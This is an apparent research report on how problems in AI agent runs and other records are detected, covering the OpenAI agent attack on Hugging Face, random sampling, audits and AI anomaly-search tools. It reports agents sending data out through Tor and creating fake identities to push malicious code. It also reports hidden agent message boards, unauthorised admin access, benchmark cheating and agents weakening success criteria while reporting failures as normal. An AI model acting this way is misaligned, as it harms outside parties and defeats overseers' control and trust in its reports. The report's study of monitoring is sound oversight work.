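AI therefore clearly helped the researchers answer the questions they had agreed on. Its effect on unprompted discovery is harder to judge. The researchers found the tampering only on their third visit, when they had more transcripts, a higher limit on model use and several days' experience with the material. Any of these could have led to the discovery.

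### How AISI and Hugging Face noticed their incidents

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's investigation began after general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team running the test started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

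The misbehaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and says such monitoring could have caught the problem sooner. The incident shows the value of an alarm that works without anyone predicting how an agent will misbehave. The alarm reported strange traffic, and people discovered the rest by opening the record. Because there was no purpose-built monitoring to compare it with, the incident doesn't show that general monitoring works better.

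A maintainer of the open-source project, who was outside AISI, recognised the code as malicious and refused it, even though the agent had created fake identities to press for its approval. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading, and found 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test, across 10 of the runs.

Hugging Face credits its own AI with much of the work of detecting the break-in. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separates real warnings from everyday noise in its security data, and a connection between several warnings revealed the break-in. This is a good example of an AI filter bringing a problem to people's attention, although such a system is supposed to find break-ins. The account is the company's own and does not establish whether simpler software would have raised the alarm as quickly.

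Even a good filter depends on someone responding to its alerts. The intruders spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that an earlier warning may have gone unread at first, though the company does not say so.

Hugging Face also used AI agents to reconstruct the attack, which involved 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The commercial models it tried first refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar blocks until OpenAI gave them access without the filters. Reviewers need to plan for this because a commercial model may refuse to read the most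 important records.

### What people at OpenAI saw before the attack

On 20 July, about a week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered its agents' part in it. But its staff had seen related behaviour since May. The table is based on the timeline in OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board |
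| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders looking into an outage found that somebody had gained administrator access to an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, tightened access and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
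| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual requests connected with that service | Staff began stopping the tests that day and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The June alert came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, which took place between 11 and 13 July. The record reached the right people, who worked out which test was responsible and that its agents were communicating. The discovery failed at the last of the four steps, because they did not think it serious enough to act on. A more sensitive filter would not have helped, since they already had the information.

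In July, the problem was that information had not spread within the company. Responders had known about the message board since 27 June, but OpenAI says that the leaders in charge on 5 and 6 July did not know it existed or see why the agents' communication mattered. They treated the incident as a security breach and fixed the weaknesses they had found. On 8 July, agents in the new tests set up another message board.

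The on-call staff's decision in June may have been reasonable at the time, though it looks bad now. Agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to behave like hackers, so scanning a network may not have seemed very strange. A fair judgment of the decision would depend on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also admits, with hindsight, that some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

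OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in Hugging Face's announcement either. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen Hugging Face credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

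Since the incident, OpenAI has reviewed the records of millions of runs. It found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model involved in the attack. The evidence was in the transcripts before the attack, but OpenAI did not search for it systematically until the attack prompted it to.

OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. That is plausible, but OpenAI checked the system against a known incident, after using hindsight to improve its searches for this type of behaviour. The June alert also shows that a team may not stop a test even when it is alerted.

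A new rule on how staff must respond to alerts addresses this more directly. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the test continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would be expected to pause such a test unless they could show that the alert was false, provided the alert counted as serious enough. They will sometimes interrupt harmless work as a result.

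### A user who noticed what the tests missed

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records who noticed problems in a much smaller system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. In eight weeks, Wu documented 22 silent failures, meaning faults that affected the running system while its automatic checks showed no problems. They stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

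The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks. Yet a person found about 70% of the failures by reading what the assistant had sent and noticing that something looked wrong, such as a daily digest that seemed shallow. Wu calls this the most productive way to detect silent failures, and now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output, with no programming allowed.

In one case, a faulty character in a web page caused error messages, which other software saved as research notes. A language model looking for themes in the notes then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the assistant sent it to the owner. Every test still passed, and reading the output helps catch such a failure only if the reader knows enough to doubt a well-written report.

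The failure that lasted 60 days involved backups to an external disk. The diagnostic tools lacked permission to examine the relevant parts of the system, so they returned empty results, which the software recorded as normal. A search of transcripts that finds nothing can be similarly misleading if the model refused to read some of them or parts were missing.

For each of the 15 failures examined, Wu also checked whether the system's regular audit, as it stood beforehand, could have prevented it. The audit could not have fully prevented any of them, though it could have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, it missed the failure because nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks Wu added afterward would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again. A list of checks seems to work well for stopping known problems from recurring but poorly for discovering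 new ones.

The study favours the human reader in some ways. Wu counted only failures that the automatic checks had missed, so the tests' detection rate was bound to be close to zero. Wu also owned the system, classified the failures with help from an AI model, and acknowledges that its operator was unusually attentive. Most importantly, one person can read a personal assistant's daily messages, but not 1,300 transcripts of millions of tokens each.

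### Incidents that nobody has reported

None of these cases has a comparison group. Nobody can rerun the attack on Hugging Face without the language model that sorted the company's warnings, and a second team would need several years to read the same transcripts without AI help. The accounts of how people first noticed the problems come mainly from the organisations concerned. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI detected or responded to its incident, because their agreement with the company excluded this.

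The cases also include only incidents that somebody eventually noticed. At AISI and OpenAI, the agents caused unusual network traffic, an outage or strange requests to internal services, all of which ordinary security tools can detect. An agent that falsified its own research results might cause none of these.

This can make alarms look much better than they are. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents with unusual traffic and 100 without, and people notice 90 of the first kind and 5 of the second. Unusual traffic would appear in 95% of the known incidents, and a researcher who studied only those might conclude that monitoring traffic catches nearly all incidents, when it would miss more than half. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time, which could give a first idea of how many incidents are missing from the record.

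## Random samples of what the filter rejects

The simplest way to look for unnoticed problems is to have people read a random sample of the rejected records. The readers get no query, only an instruction to report anything that seems wrong or strange. Every rejected record has the same chance of being read, however low the filter ranked it.

### How much a sample can find

Let p be the prevalence of anomalies among the rejected records and n the number of records in the sample. One randomly chosen record has no anomaly with probability 1 − p. If there are far more rejected records than the team samples, all n of them have no anomaly with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of drawing at least one anomaly is therefore

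1 − (1 − p)^n

A random sample of 300 records has about a 95% chance of including at least one anomaly if 1% of the rejected records contain one. If only 0.05% do (5 transcripts in 10,000, as in the earlier example), the chance is about 14%, and the team would have to read about 6,000 records to raise it to 95%.

A team that finds no anomalies in a random sample of n rejected records can still estimate an upper limit on how common they are. If a fraction p of the rejected records are anomalies, the chance of finding none in the sample is about (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After checking 300 records without finding an anomaly, the team can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the rejected records are anomalies. If the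 filter rejected 10,000 records, up to about 100 could still be anomalies.

All of this assumes that readers notice every anomaly they see. If they notice each one with probability q, the formula uses p × q instead of p, and the rule of three becomes 3/(nq). The table gives the results for 300 records. The 60% comes from the earlier example of a team reading raw transcripts, and the 21.7% is the share of physicians who noticed the misplaced eye examination in a radiology report.

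| Chance of noticing an anomaly | Chance of a discovery at 1% prevalence | Chance of a discovery at 0.05% prevalence | Upper limit on prevalence if readers find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 14% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 84% | 9% | 1.7% |
| 21.7% | 48% | 3% | 4.6% |

The lower rows may be the realistic ones, since people miss more when problems are rare.

A random sample is more useful when there are many kinds of problem, because readers can come across any of them. Suppose the rejected records contain 20 kinds of anomaly, each in a different 0.05% of records. A sample of 300 has only a 14% chance of including any particular kind, but a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20. Repeated sampling improves the chance of finding a particular kind. A team that reads 300 new records every month has about an 83% chance of drawing it within a year, if the problem continues at the same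 rate.

### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Lawyers already sample what their filters reject. In a US lawsuit, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, and it usually finds them with search terms or machine learning. The law firm Sidley describes a check called an elusion test, in which the side handing over documents reviews a random sample of its "null set", the documents that no search term matched and those that reviewers judged irrelevant.

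In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent dispute over fans worn around the neck, the two sides disagreed about whether Deal Genius had handed over all its relevant emails. Deal Genius had to redo part of its search and run an elusion test. According to the decision published by FindLaw, the null set contained 590,706 documents, and a sample of 2,397 included two more relevant documents.

The sample of rejected documents contained two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%, which suggests that the search missed about 490. Because the sample contained only two, the 95% confidence interval for that estimate is wide, from roughly 60 to 1,800. Recall can also be poor even when the rate is low. If the search had found 490 relevant documents, its recall would be only about 50%, even though only about one in 1,200 rejected documents was relevant.

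The two sides had until 20 March 2023 to discuss whether to change the search terms. After Deal Genius handed over the two documents, neither side raised the test again until a conference on 11 April.

In a case involving the City of Rockford, a court required an elusion test for an ordinary keyword search and found the burden reasonable, according to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*. Elusion tests are popular partly because relevant documents are often rare. Estimating recall directly would then require a very large sample, according to *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence.

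ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that testing only the null set can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked as relevant and those they marked as irrelevant. Otherwise, a team could count irrelevant documents as relevant, or miss relevant ones that a reviewer wrongly marked as irrelevant.

An elusion test measures recall, so its readers judge each document against a query and could rightly mark evidence of a bribe as irrelevant if the query is about something else. A team could add a question to the form asking whether anything else in the document looks wrong. This would take little extra work, because someone is already reading the document.

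### METR's check for missing transcripts

Wijk and colleagues used a similar test to estimate how much of the agents' activity was missing from their transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. They drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and had an AI agent search for the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the AI agent found the writers of only three of those in the first set of transcripts. OpenAI then repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them.

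Once they had the larger set, the researchers drew another 100 messages. This time the AI agent traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author, but found no author for one. With one failure in 100, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is just under 5%, so the sample supports the researchers' belief that they had the agents behind at least 95% of the activity. The transcripts recorded somewhat less of the activity, because some had gaps or ended early.

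The test was worthwhile, since 100 messages were enough to show that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. But it only checked whether transcripts were included, not whether anyone would notice problems in them. The AI agent could trace a message to a transcript without anyone noticing that the same transcript contained falsified results. The agent also missed some of what it was searching for. When OpenAI later searched the first set in more detail, it found the writers of six of the 15 messages, not three. The sample also came from a single message board, so it could not show how much the agents communicated elsewhere.

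Reading a random sample of whole transcripts would have been impractical, given their length. Wijk and colleagues did read some random passages, but anomalies are much rarer among passages than among transcripts. If 1% of transcripts contain an anomaly, and it takes up one passage out of 1,000, only 0.001% of passages are anomalous.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs one of the largest programmes of random checks. Its ordinary audits target tax returns that a scoring model rates as likely to be wrong, and examiners concentrate on specific issues. Its National Research Program instead divides taxpayers into groups and selects returns at random from each group, about 15,000 a year in total. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, so they come much closer to reading without looking for a particular problem.

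*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IRS uses the random audits to find new areas of non-compliance, estimate how much tax goes unpaid and train the scoring model. The IRS does not train the model on the targeted audits, which prevents a feedback loop that can leave a category with too little attention.

Honest taxpayers selected for random audits may have to pay an adviser, spend a long time collecting documents and endure stress. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) calls these taxpayers "guinea pigs" and proposes compensating those whose tax bill does not change.

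Henderson and colleagues tested whether the IRS could combine random and targeted selection. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to compare methods of choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. After the first two years, each method could use results from its earlier choices. The table shows how much unpaid tax each method found, how far its estimate of average under-reporting, averaged over repeated runs, was from the true value, and how many of its audits found less than $200.

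| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted amounts plus some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| At random, with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 37.6% |

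The three methods that used predictions found about the same amount of tax, given the uncertainty in the results. Adding randomness therefore cost little revenue, while giving up targeting altogether cost about 70% of the revenue. Targeting alone worked better than the feedback-loop argument would lead one to expect. Henderson and colleagues think this may be because tax returns vary so much that the model's mistakes led it to explore. They warn that this accidental exploration might not be enough with a larger population.

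The random audits also show how much examiners can miss when they check a record closely. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues analysed 105,167 of these audits from 2006 to 2013 in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2025). Examiners found that most income groups had failed to report 4% to 5% of their income, but that the richest 0.01% of taxpayers had failed to report less than 1%.

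Random audits missed much of the evasion by the richest taxpayers. According to Equitable Growth's *Tax evasion at the top of the U.S. income distribution*, hundreds of people who later admitted to hiding offshore assets had been randomly audited in the preceding years, and the examiners had not detected those assets. Examiners also usually did not check whether taxpayers' private businesses had reported their income properly. When the IRS randomly audited one type of private business directly, it found that about 20% of net income was unreported. Guyton and colleagues blame the audit procedures of the time and do not consider this an inherent weakness of random audits.

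The IRS tries to correct its estimates for what its examiners miss. *Tax Gap* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office, reports that this correction raises the estimate of tax lost to individuals' under-reporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If the correction is right, even close examination detects only about half of the lost tax.

### Customs checks

Customs data give the clearest evidence of what random checks can find that targeting misses. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) used import records from three African countries. Because officers there had inspected nearly every shipment, the researchers could simulate a system that inspected only 10% and still know what it had missed.

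The system retrained every week on the shipments it had inspected. One version always chose the shipments most likely to be fraudulent, while the other used a tenth of its inspections on random shipments. The table shows how much extra duty each version collected, as a share of the most it could have collected with the same number of inspections. The figures are averages for the final 13 weeks.

| Country | Targeting only | 90% targeted, 10% random |
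|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

The random inspections themselves affected only about 1% of the revenue on average, so the large gain in country T came from what the model learned from them. Trade there was changing quickly. For example, a different country became the main supplier of one category of goods in 2017. The version without random inspections kept inspecting what had looked suspicious in the past.

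Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, repeated the exercise with a different model and a fourth country. Over the last two years of data from country T, targeting alone collected 9.0% of the possible revenue, slightly less than the 9.7% from inspecting shipments at random. It collected only 1.1% of the possible revenue from new importers. A system that adjusted its share of random checks as trade changed collected 13.2%.

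Random checks did not help everywhere. The best share of random checks was 10% in country T and 20% in country C, but zero in the other two. In country M, the adjustable system collected 56% of the possible revenue over the whole period, compared with 62% for targeting alone. A team can't easily tell in advance which of these countries its own situation resembles, and if it uses only targeted checks, it may not collect the data that would show a change.

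The customs results concern new patterns of a known problem. The simulation also assumed that officers recognised every fraudulent shipment they inspected, so it measured which records reached them, not what they noticed. An audit team whose filter never retrains would not get the main benefit seen in country T and would gain only from the anomalies its readers noticed in the random sample.

### Sampling for rare but severe problems

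A team most worried about rare, severe problems can sample more heavily where those problems would do the most harm. The IRS similarly oversamples high earners. In the data Guyton and colleagues used, 12,003 of the audited taxpayers were in the top 1% by reported income, about 11 times as many as a simple random sample would include.

Suppose a filter rejects 10,000 transcripts, including 500 in which the agent had access to customers' data. The team has time to read 300. It could draw them at random from all 10,000, or draw 200 from the 500 sensitive transcripts and 100 from the other 9,500. The table shows the chance of drawing at least one of five anomalies.

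| | Four anomalies in the sensitive group, one elsewhere | All five elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 300 from the whole collection | 14% | 14% |
| 200 sensitive, 100 others | 87% | 5% |

The second design is much better if the team has chosen the right group and worse if it hasn't. The team therefore still needs to read some material outside the group, although it will usually find nothing.

To estimate the total number of anomalies, the team must correct for the uneven sampling. It read 200 of the 500 sensitive transcripts, so each anomaly it finds there counts as 2.5, while each one it finds among the others counts as 95. This method, known as Horvitz-Thompson weighting, is correct on average, but a single find in the larger group can change the estimate a lot. The risk-weighted method in the tax simulation had the same weakness. Its estimates were almost exactly right on average, but they varied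 about twice as much from run to run as those from a random sample.

The chance of selection can also vary from record to record. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong characteristics of fraud. It recommends making each claim's chance of investigation proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. But a claim with a predicted probability near zero would then almost never be investigated, even if it contained a problem unrelated to that prediction. Setting a minimum chance of selection for every record would prevent this.

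*Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) considers a ship with 5,000 containers, one of which is thought to hold something illegal, such as explosives. Customs officers can use a risk profile to estimate the probability that each container holds it. Nobody can make such estimates for an unknown risk, so a team has to base its sampling on how much damage an unnoticed problem could do.

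### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Random sampling can't show how many anomalies readers missed in the records they read. If two people read the same records separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

Suppose Ana finds 12 anomalies and Ben finds 10, and six of these are the same. Ben found six of Ana's 12, or half. If he is equally good at finding the rest, his 10 are half of the total, so there are about 20. In general, if the reviewers find a and b anomalies and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

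N = (a × b) / m

Together, Ana and Ben found 16 different anomalies (12 + 10 − 6), so they probably both missed about four.

The calculation assumes that the two reviewers' findings are independent, meaning that Ben is just as likely to notice an anomaly that Ana missed as one she noticed. The reviewers therefore must not discuss the records or see the same AI marks. Even then, the assumption usually fails because some anomalies are easier to notice than others.

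For example, suppose there are 20 obvious anomalies and 20 subtle ones. Each reviewer notices 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so each finds 20 on average. About 16.4 of these will be found by both reviewers, which gives an estimated total of 24.4. Together they find 23.6 different anomalies, so they would conclude that they had missed about one. They would actually have missed more than 16, nearly all of them subtle.

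It is therefore safer to treat the estimate as a minimum when reviewers are likely to notice the same things. Two runs of one AI model are a particularly poor choice because they may miss mostly the same problems. An accountant and an engineer would probably be less likely to find the same problems just because they look for similar things, but the estimate would still leave out any kind of problem that neither could recognise.

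## Using AI to search without a specific question

A person who reads 300 of 10,000 rejected transcripts will probably miss a problem that occurs in only five of the 10,000, but an AI system can read them all. This is the best argument against the worry that AI filters end unprompted discovery. A team doesn't need a narrow query and can instead ask the system to group the records, compare them or pick out whatever looks strange. The system can also draw on wider knowledge of accounting, software and law than any one reviewer has.

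AI can also read everything cheaply. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to sort conversations with its AI assistant, Claude, and estimates that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. A person reading one conversation a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 208 working days to read that many.

### Grouping records and naming the groups

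Clio works in five steps:

1. A language model extracts a chosen attribute from each conversation, such as a short statement of the task the user wanted done.
2. Another model turns each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups embeddings that lie close together.
3. A language model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary for it.
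4. The system arranges the groups, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy from broad topics to narrow ones.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map, which they can colour by, for example, how often Claude refused a request.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

Grouping records can reveal problems that no single record contains. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were part of a coordinated effort to abuse the service, and removed them.

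Clio is much worse at finding rare problems. Tamkin and colleagues write that it is not useful for identifying a single example of extreme misuse. If five transcripts among 10,000 were strange, Clio would probably put them in larger groups whose titles describe the other members. For example, a transcript of an agent opening a file of passwords while fixing a bug would be grouped under "fixing bugs".

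The attribute chosen in the first step also works like a query. If the attribute is the user's task, two conversations about the same task go into the same group even if Claude lied in one of them. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to look for risks it had not foreseen, but it first had Claude select conversations about US politics and voting. Most of the election-related activity it then removed was ordinary campaign work, which its policies already banned.

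### Comparing two sets of records

A team can also ask how one set of records differs from another, such as this year's expense claims from last year's. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used language models to do this in two stages. One model read samples from both sets and proposed descriptions of the difference, such as "is military-related". Another checked how often each description was true in a larger sample, and the system ranked the descriptions by the result. "The claimant approved their own claim" would rank high if it were true of 4% of this year's claims and 0.5% of last year's.

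On 54 tasks, the best version produced a description similar to one written by a person 76% of the time. That version used GPT-3, so a current model should do considerably better.

The choice of samples matters because two sets of records may be almost identical. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) explains that random samples from overlapping sets may not show a model the difference. For each set, its method draws 25 texts from the 5% that best represent the difference.

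Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, compare groups of AI agents and leave it to people to judge what counts as misbehaviour. A language model first summarises every action without details of the particular project, so that searching for a function looks the same in all projects. The tool then places the summaries on a map, with similar actions close together, and calculates for each group g and point p

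Δ(g, p) = f(g, p) − average of f(h, p) over all other groups h

Here f is the density of a group's actions around that point. If 2% of one model's actions are in a small region of the map, and other models average 0.1%, the difference there is large. A reviewer reads a few actions from the regions with the largest differences.

Comparing groups can reveal misbehaviour that nobody knew to look for, but only if at least one group misbehaves less than another. If all the agents cheat equally often in the same way, the comparison will show no difference. Similarly, comparing two years' ledgers won't reveal a false cleaning bill that appears every month in both. Comparing the ledger with a similar company's might, if somebody thought to do it.

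### Outliers and the "other" pile

Statistical outlier detection scores each record by how far it is from normal. Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*, do this for teams of AI agents using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The input, X, is a list of features from the agents' logs, such as how long each agent ran and how many tokens it used. The score is the distance between the input and the rebuilt version, X′:

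error = d(X′, X)

The network learns to rebuild the logs it trains on, so it should rebuild ordinary runs well and strange ones badly. Suppose a typical run takes 10 minutes and uses 20 tools. The network might rebuild a run that takes 10 minutes and uses 90 tools as one that takes 12 minutes and uses 30, an error of about 60 if the two features count equally.

A language model can provide a similar score without special training. A word's surprise is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it, so a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprise of about 10 bits. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) points out that a very surprising passage could be an anomaly or text an attacker inserted, but it could also be rare, meaningful information.

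Some problems are not statistically unusual. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that some behaviour is anomalous only relative to the agent's task or to safety requirements. For example, deleting files is normal for an agent clearing a disk but alarming for one that is supposed to be reading a report.

Another method is to sort records into known categories and read what is left over. The team defines the kinds of record it expects, and a model estimates the probability that each record belongs to each kind or to "none of these". Reviewers read the records for which "none of these" is the most probable or no category reaches a minimum probability, so no record is chosen for matching a named problem. If 2% of 10,000 transcripts are left over, reviewers have 200 to read.

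*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system with this option for individual steps in agents' runs, though it is still experimental. A record reaches the pile only if it fits no category well, so a step in which an agent opens a password file would be left out if there were a category for "opens a file". Dar also warns that behaviour changes over time, so old categories can impose a "stale lens" on new data.

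The categories can come from the records themselves. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) builds them from agents' own reasoning, with patterns such as "keeps acting without diagnostic checks". The analysis stops at saturation, when further runs add nothing new. This approach is more open than a fixed list, but it can easily stop before a rare behaviour turns up. By the rule of three, if 100 random runs in a row add no new category, behaviour missing from the list could still occur in up to about 3% of runs.

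LumiMAS shows how a system can lose an anomaly after detecting it. After the autoencoder flags a log, an AI agent labels it as one of a fixed set of known problems or as "benign". The agent would therefore mislabel a new kind of problem or treat it as a false alarm. Adding an "other" label would be an easy improvement.

### Finds that nobody had asked for

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. They analysed some of the transcripts with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find behaviour described in a rubric. One benchmark, TAU-bench, has agents handle requests from airline customers. Its official code included an agent that learned from worked examples, and through the Docent analysis the researchers found that these examples included questions from the test. They had already spent $1,000 on the affected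 runs and had to exclude the results.

This discovery was only partly unprompted, because one rubric asked about cheating, including access to leaked answers. The published rubric lists leaked examples in a prompt as something to flag, but Kapoor and colleagues revised their rubrics as they worked, so they may have added this after the discovery. Still, they were checking how agents behaved, and they learned that the benchmark itself was faulty.

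They believe the leak would have gone unnoticed without automated analysis. They may be right, though anyone who compared the file with the test questions could have found it in minutes. They checked samples of flags from three other rubrics by hand, and between 87% and 100% were correct. They give no such figure for the cheating rubric, so the number of false leads it produced is unknown.

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes a case from May 2025 in which the false leads are better documented. Heelan had found a security flaw by hand in ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and wanted to see whether OpenAI's o3 model could find it too. The flaw was a use-after-free, meaning that a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. Given about 3,300 lines of code, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and produced 28 false reports.

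Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code and ran it another 100 times. Only one run found the known flaw, but a report from another run described a use-after-free elsewhere that he had not known about.

The model had done what Heelan asked, since the prompt told it to look for use-after-free flaws. Heelan came closer to an unprompted discovery, because he was measuring o3's performance when he noticed that one of the unexpected reports was right. He puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. If each report takes ten minutes to check, finding one real flaw takes more than eight hours. That time is well spent on a security flaw in Linux, but an audit team might not accept it for a doubtful expense claim.

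False reports can also make true ones easy to miss. Heelan realised from the new report that his proposed repair for the first flaw was inadequate. Some of o3's earlier reports had already taken this into account, but he doubts he would have read them all carefully enough to notice. o3 is far out of date, so its error rates are a poor guide to current systems.

Hodoscope provides a stronger example from 2026. In the Commit0 benchmark, agents have to rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. When Zhong and colleagues compared models, they saw that MiniMax-M2.5 used the project's version history unusually often. The history still contained the original code, which the agent was copying. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

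Zhong and colleagues also measured how many other actions a reviewer would read before reaching a clear case of cheating, both on Commit0 and on two benchmarks where cheating was already known. The table gives the averages.

| Benchmark | In Hodoscope's order | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 (new discovery) | 0 | 5 |
| SWE-bench (known problem) | 2 | 28 |
| ImpossibleBench (known problem) | 3 | 90 |

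These are very few false leads, and the true numbers may be even lower, because the strict rules for recognising cheating could have missed some cases. But the count starts with the group of runs that turned out to contain the cheating. A reviewer who did not know which group to open would also have to read actions from the others.

The tool saved little reading in making the new discovery. Someone opening MiniMax-M2.5's actions at random would have found the copying after about five others. Perhaps the problem had lasted mainly because nobody was reading those actions. This kind of cheating was also already known elsewhere, as agents had used version history to cheat on SWE-bench.

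### What AI overlooks

An AI system can read a record and miss a problem in it. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent used version history to look up the answer to a SWE-bench task. The model called it "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after reading a report about this form of cheating. Descriptions of what people found with Hodoscope later made weaker AI judges somewhat more accurate on ImpossibleBench. An AI system can therefore search for a problem once it has been discovered, but in this case people had to discover it first.

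More extreme failures come from AI systems that do research on their own. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents propose ideas, run experiments and check each other's work. In one case, a robot running a control program never touched the target object in 1,280 attempts, but every attempt was reported as completed normally and the system did not detect the failure. Videos from the robotics experiments showed grippers closing on empty air and objects floating, and the agents accepted these as valid evidence. After repeated failures, agents also weakened the definition of success, in one instance raising the success rate from zero to 100%.

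Sun and colleagues think the agents fail because they have no model of what a normal result looks like. Agents would also need such a model to follow any instruction to report oddities. The researchers conclude that, at present, only a person who keeps watching can catch such failures.

The evidence is too limited to support such a general conclusion. The examples come from the researchers' own system, without a count of the anomalies its agents caught or a comparison with human researchers. AGON's instructions are also deliberately short, so a separate model with detailed instructions to check for implausible results might do better. But a separate model could still miss problems, since the analysis agents in the METR and Redwood Research investigation tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

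Detectors can also miss kinds of anomalies that their designers did not imagine. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (Berghaus, 2026), a language model rewrote a short program about 100 times in an hour to find anomalies in measurements taken over time. Berghaus scored each version on artificial anomalies, such as a frozen sensor or a cycle with the wrong timing, and calls the generator of these anomalies "an explicit prior over what an anomaly can look like". The best programs did very well on established benchmarks that the search had not used, so they had learned more than the artificial cases. But the scoring did not reward programs for catching kinds of anomalies missing from the artificial set.

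LumiMAS acknowledges that it does not directly model failures in which agents check their work badly, although some of these may show up as unusual running times or token counts.

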